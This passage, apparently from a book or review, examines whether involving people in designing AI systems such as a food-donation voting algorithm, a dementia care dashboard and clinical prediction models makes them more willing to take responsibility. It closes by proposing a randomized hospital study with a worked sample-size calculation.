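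Three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers helped to design an algorithm for these choices. It works as follows:

1. Each participant builds a computer model of his or her own judgement about who should receive donations.
2. When a new donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients.
3. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking.
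4. The organisation's staff receive a recommendation with an explanation, to help them decide.

Suppose five models rank a shelter, a food pantry and a church. First place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Three models put the shelter first, the pantry second and the church last, while two put the pantry first, the church second and the shelter last. The shelter gets 6 points, the pantry 7 and the church 2, so the system recommends the pantry even though most of the models ranked the shelter first. A participant can therefore know how her own model ranks the options and still not foresee what the system will recommend.

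Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they considered the combined algorithm fair and trustworthy. When Lee and colleagues ran it on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Building the models also made participants more aware of how algorithms work and exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. But the method may have influenced the beliefs it was meant to record.

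The 412 Food Rescue project is good evidence that ordinary people can shape the values in a system, and some evidence that they learn from doing so. Its main findings do not include whether anyone felt answerable for a charity that went without food. People there disagreed about how to balance fairness against efficiency, which a vote can settle. The method would have been less useful in the breast cancer case, because combining doctors' opinions about treatment would not have revealed what was missing from the hospital's training data.

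A later project also gave participants control over the voting rule. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), citizens decided together how the algorithm should balance individual votes against shared values, then reviewed 30 proposals for local projects. Each citizen received a "voting receipt" showing how the algorithm had spent their part of a virtual budget. With it, participants could at least explain their own part in the result to neighbours who disliked it.

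*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute. It suggests measuring how much each model adds to the results and paying contributors accordingly. The same measurements might help trace a bad result to particular models. However, the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they stress that they did not put collective governance into practice. A contributor's model could be a major cause of a result even if she had no control over how people used it.

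### A dashboard for dementia care

*Making Co-Design More Responsible*, by Lukkien, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues, describes a system closer to the hospital's, a dashboard for professional caregivers that combines data about the sleep, movement, mood and medication of people with dementia. Care organisations, research institutes and companies from the Netherlands, Italy, Taiwan and Denmark designed it with caregivers and others in four steps.

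| Step | People | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Care staff, managers, technical staff, local officials, people with dementia and informal carers | Discussed what the dashboard should do and for whom |
| 2 | 48 | Care staff, data specialists and managers | Tried the monitoring devices and ranked the data by importance |
| 3 | 21 | Data specialists and innovation staff, including part-time nurses | Sketched three pages of the dashboard |
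| 4 | 33 | Caregivers, alarm-centre staff and innovation staff | Carried out six tasks on a clickable mock-up and discussed it |

The developers turned the results into two successive mock-ups. Participants in the later steps wanted the dashboard to interpret the data and point out urgent changes, because a screen full of measurements would overload them. They suggested that alarms show a room number instead of a name to protect privacy. They also wanted people to remain in charge of decisions. They proposed that the dashboard start with patterns, alarms and predictions, and add recommendations only after caregivers had experience with it.

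They said much less about what might go wrong. Only one participant mentioned training, and nobody suggested a practical way to make the dashboard's reasoning clear. Lukkien and colleagues also surveyed the project's own members, and the 12 who completed the questionnaire gave more specific answers. Members worried that caregivers would rely on the dashboard more than on their own observations. They proposed teaching caregivers to form their own judgement first, and adding ways to report implausible suggestions and adjust alarms to each client.

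The comparison is uneven because the survey asked project members directly about possible harms, while the design sessions focused on what the dashboard could offer. Lukkien and colleagues conclude that sessions focused on opportunities can leave gaps in people's knowledge of the risks. A hospital could avoid some of these gaps by asking doctors which patients a system might harm as well as which features they would like.

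The participants also changed from step to step. People with dementia and informal carers joined only the first step, and few caregivers were present when participants sketched the dashboard's pages. A nurse who joined only for the final test could comment on the dashboard but had missed the earlier choices about its purpose and data.

The questionnaire in the last step measured usability. In the discussion that followed, the researchers asked whether the dashboard guided caregivers' decisions too much, and whether participants preferred accurate information or information they could understand. Neither exercise tested whether participants understood how the dashboard would reach its conclusions. Responsibility was one of six ethical principles in the survey of project members, but not one of the seven themes that Lukkien and colleagues drew from the project.

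### Health professionals who built their own models

A Dutch training course comes closer to showing how people take responsibility while they design. In 2019, fourteen professionals, nearly all from large organisations that treat mental illness or addiction, spent four months learning the basics of machine learning. About half were mainly clinicians and the rest mainly data analysts. Alone or in pairs, they worked on models for their own organisations, for example to predict relapses, drop-outs or treatment costs. An ethnographer attended the four training days and used interviews and questionnaires.

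The professionals had expected clear rules but often did not get them. When one asked how strictly to remove variables from a dataset, the teacher answered that it was a matter of balance. Such choices made them uneasy because they could see that the results would depend partly on their own decisions. In response, several involved other people by setting up advisory groups, starting online chats with psychiatrists and getting themselves invited to the relevant meetings. They also tended to prefer a model they could explain and question to one that predicted slightly better but was harder to understand.

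Most of the projects were unfinished when the course ended. Two professionals who had nearly completed theirs still wanted to learn more before anyone used the models in practice, and one was alarmed at how easily a person could get the analysis wrong. Such hesitation can be useful. In the hospital case, a doctor who had learned enough to hesitate over the ranking might have postponed the operation.

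This is the most direct evidence from any of these projects that taking part can lead people to accept responsibility, but it is weak. The teacher selected the professionals from people who were already interested, and there was no comparison group. The professionals were also learning to do the developers' work, so the findings may not apply to doctors who only attend a few design meetings. No patients or patients' representatives took part, although most of the models were meant to improve patients' treatment.

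### Researchers who suspend responsibility

People who build a system can also decline responsibility for what happens to it later. Willem, Buyx and Müller (2025) studied a group of researchers from several disciplines who were developing machine learning to support medical decisions. *Publication on Responsibility in Healthcare AI* examines how these researchers thought about their responsibility for the technology's later effects on patients as their work moved from the laboratory into practice.

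The researchers pointed to tensions within science and to how much would change before their work reached a clinic. Other people would take it over and use it later, in a different place. Willem and colleagues call the result "suspension of responsibility". They also note that regulators have not taken up proposals to make scientists partly responsible for errors.

This finding challenges the view that knowledge and control are enough to make people willing to answer for a system. The researchers had more knowledge of the model and more control over it than doctors usually gain from a workshop. Their reasons had some merit, because a hospital can use a model on patients it wasn't designed for. But if they could foresee that possibility, Smith and colleagues' account would still give them a duty to reduce the risk or warn the hospital, even if they didn't feel responsible.

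The study raises less doubt about participation by future users. Doctors who help design a hospital's system may still work there when it starts to rank treatments, and they will meet the patients. If distance from the clinic explains why researchers suspend responsibility, participation should work better for people who keep using the system than for those who leave after the launch. The study covers only one group of researchers and what they expected, so it cannot show how they would react if a patient were harmed.

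### Trust and usability are different from responsibility

There is very little evidence that participation makes people more responsible. The projects give fairly good evidence that it can improve screens and explanations and fit them to the way people work, and weaker evidence that participants come to understand AI better. The evidence on willingness to answer for the results comes from the Dutch course, which had no comparison group, and Willem and colleagues' study, which suggests that building a system is not enough to make people willing.

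Evidence about trust cannot fill this gap. Rambach and colleagues report that co-creation seemed to increase trust in some projects, and supporters often treat this as a success. But a doctor who trusts a system because she helped design it may check its recommendations less carefully. A well-designed screen could also make it easier to approve a recommendation without reading the notes. Both effects would be dangerous if the system were sometimes wrong, because even very experienced reviewers often follow bad advice.

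Researchers would need to measure what people know and do, as well as ask whether they feel responsible. Nearly all of the cardiologists Drogt and colleagues interviewed already assigned full responsibility to the health professional, and a questionnaire can hardly detect an improvement if most people give that answer from the start.

### A study that could test the link

Such a study would have to separate the effect of having a say from the effect of receiving more information. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning hospital departments to four groups before the hospitals introduced a new decision support system.

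| Group | Learns about the data and test results | Gives its views | Makes binding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | No |
| Briefing | Yes | No | No |
| Consultation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The departments in the decision group would choose, for example, which warnings the system showed and which patients doctors could not use it for. Their choices might improve the system, and their doctors could then perform better just because of the software. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would match each deciding department with one department from each of the other three groups and give all four the version the deciding department chose.

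After six months, the researchers would ask the doctors which of 20 invented patients the system was likely to get wrong. They would also plant errors in simulated cases, so that no real patient was at risk, and count how many the doctors caught. Each doctor would then explain one of these errors to an actor playing the patient. Assessors who did not know which group the doctor was in would judge whether the explanation was honest and complete.

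The hospitals would also ask every doctor to compare ten recommendations with patients' outcomes each month, which would show whether doctors kept up a forward-looking duty without reminders. The researchers should measure trust, usability and felt responsibility separately, to see whether they rose as doctors did more checks or rose even though doctors did not.

The study would have to be large. Suppose half of the doctors with ordinary training kept up the monthly checks, and the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% at the usual .05 threshold. If every doctor acted independently, the number needed in each group would be:

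n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167

Doctors in the same department influence one another, so the number needed in each group is higher. With ten doctors in each department and a modest correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, it rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 242. This requires 25 departments in each group, or 100 altogether. A small pilot with simulated patients would be a sensible start, but it could detect only much larger effects.

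If the briefing group did as well as the decision group, hospitals could get most of the benefit by giving doctors clear information about the data and test results, without lengthy design meetings. If only the decision group improved, that would support the claim that people need real control. If doctors in the decision group felt more responsible but caught no more errors and made no more checks, participation would have added to their burden without making patients safer.

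The researchers could also test the fear that consulting doctors shifts blame onto them. They could show mock jurors the same injury and vary only whether the doctor's department had received ordinary training, been consulted or made the design decisions. If jurors blamed the consulted doctor more than the one with ordinary training, even after learning that the developers had ignored his department's advice, hospitals would have a reason not to consult doctors without also giving them power over the design.
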